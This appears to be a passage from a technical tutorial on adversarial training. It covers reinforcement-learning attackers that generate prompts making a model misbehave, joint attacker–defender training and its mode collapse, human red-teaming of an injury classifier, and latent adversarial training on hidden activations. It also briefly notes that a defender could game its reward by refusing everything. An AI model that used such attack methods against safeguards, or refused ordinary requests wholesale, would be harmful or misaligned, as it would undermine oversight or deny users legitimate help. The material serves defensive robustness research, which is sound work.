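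The drawback is a noisy training signal. Suppose the attacker chooses between two prompts, only one of which succeeds, and currently picks that one 20% of the time. If a single adjustable number sets this probability, a success contributes 0.8 to the estimated gradient and a failure contributes 0. The average, 0.16, is correct, but the attacker learns nothing from four out of five attempts. If only one prompt in 10,000 succeeded, training would hardly begin.

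If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies, the attacker will learn to provoke those replies. The same problem occurs when a GAN draws the wrong digit and the image is counted as a successful attack.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

A defender model can train on the attacker's prompts while the attacker is still learning. The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a bad reply, and the defender earns one when it replies well. The defender must also train on ordinary requests, because otherwise it could earn its reward by refusing everything.

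To keep its prompts readable, the attacker usually pays a penalty for moving away from the language model it started as. Let $p_0$ be that model's distribution over prompts and $\beta$ the weight of a KL penalty. The best attacker then has

$$p(s) \propto p_0(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}$$

A GAN with a KL realism penalty performs the same reweighting, which explains one way an attacker loses variety.

Suppose two kinds of prompt always succeed. The starting model writes the common kind 1% of the time and the rare kind 0.01% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained attacker writes the common kind 98.6% of the time and the rare kind 1.0%. It succeeds over 99% of the time, but it still writes the common kind 100 times as often as the rare kind. The defender therefore rarely trains against the rare kind, although it is just as dangerous.

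Joint training can correct this. Once the defender handles the common kind of prompt, those prompts get no reward, and the best attacker for the new defender writes the rare kind 69% of the time. With a fixed target, the common kind would still be rewarded, so training would not push the attacker to switch.

A real attacker may not make that switch. If it has stopped writing the rare kind, it never receives the reward that would lead it to start again. The defender may also stop resisting the common kind once those attacks disappear from training. These problems, mode collapse and cycling, also occur in image attacks, and similar remedies apply: rewarding prompts unlike earlier ones, keeping a collection of old attacks, and testing with a newly trained attacker.

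### People as attackers

People can find failures that an automatic judge or a trained attacker would miss. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) studied this for systems that must avoid one kind of catastrophic failure. Its example task was to continue a story without describing an injury. A classifier filtered the continuations, people looked for descriptions of injury that it let through, and the classifier was then trained on what they found.

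The setting assumes that careful oversight can recognise every failure but is too expensive to apply to every output during deployment. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, the paper instead measures the failure rate on deliberately difficult examples and the effort needed to find another such example.

Adversarial training doubled the time that people with a software tool needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. At these rates, an attacker working for eight hours would still find about 18 failures, down from 37.

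For text, time to failure has an advantage over robust accuracy because it needs no perturbation budget. But it depends on the skill of the people and the quality of their tool, so a better tool could reduce the time again without any change to the classifier.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training avoids discrete tokens by attacking inside the model. "Latent" here refers to the hidden activations of the model being trained, whereas latent training of image classifiers usually perturbs the code of a separate generator. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations that the early layers compute from a text $x$, and let $g_\theta$ be the remaining layers. Training then solves

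$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the desired reply. Activations are continuous, so the attack can use ordinary gradient steps like those of PGD, and it needs neither a generator nor a search over prompts. The attacker can raise the loss on the desired reply, or aim at a particular bad reply by making it more likely.

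Attacking the activations can take much less computation than searching over prompts. A search that tries 100 changes to a prompt in each of 50 rounds runs the model 5,000 times. An attack on the activations with ten steps needs ten forward and ten backward passes. If the perturbation enters after the eighth of 32 layers, each pass covers only the last 24.

Because the method perturbs activations instead of text, some perturbations lead to activations that no text could produce. The model may use capacity on these impossible cases. Training may also miss real attacks that change the activations by more than $\varepsilon$, or in a layer that it did not perturb. A large $\varepsilon$ may turn one request into another, and a person can't check whether the desired reply is still correct by looking at the activations, as they could with a slightly altered photograph. The attack also leaves no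 prompt to read. A developer therefore has to test the trained model with attacks written in text.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small image perturbations, plenty of real training images | PGD training | Several passes for every update |
| Small image perturbations, few real training images | PGD training with diffusion images | Millions of images to generate and long training |
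| The same, but image generation must be fast | PGD training with GAN images | Smaller gains in most comparisons so far |
| PGD training takes too long | FGSM with a learned starting point, or short PGD attacks | Some loss of robustness against full PGD training |
| Larger changes to images | Search through a GAN or diffusion model | People must check the labels |
| A few weaknesses of a fixed language model | Search over prompts | A new search for each prompt |
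| Many attacks on a language model that is still training | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Loss of variety and mistakes by the judge |
| Rare failures with serious consequences | People with software tools | Minutes of work for each failure |
| General hardening of a language model | Latent adversarial training | No readable attacks, and uncertain protection against real prompts |
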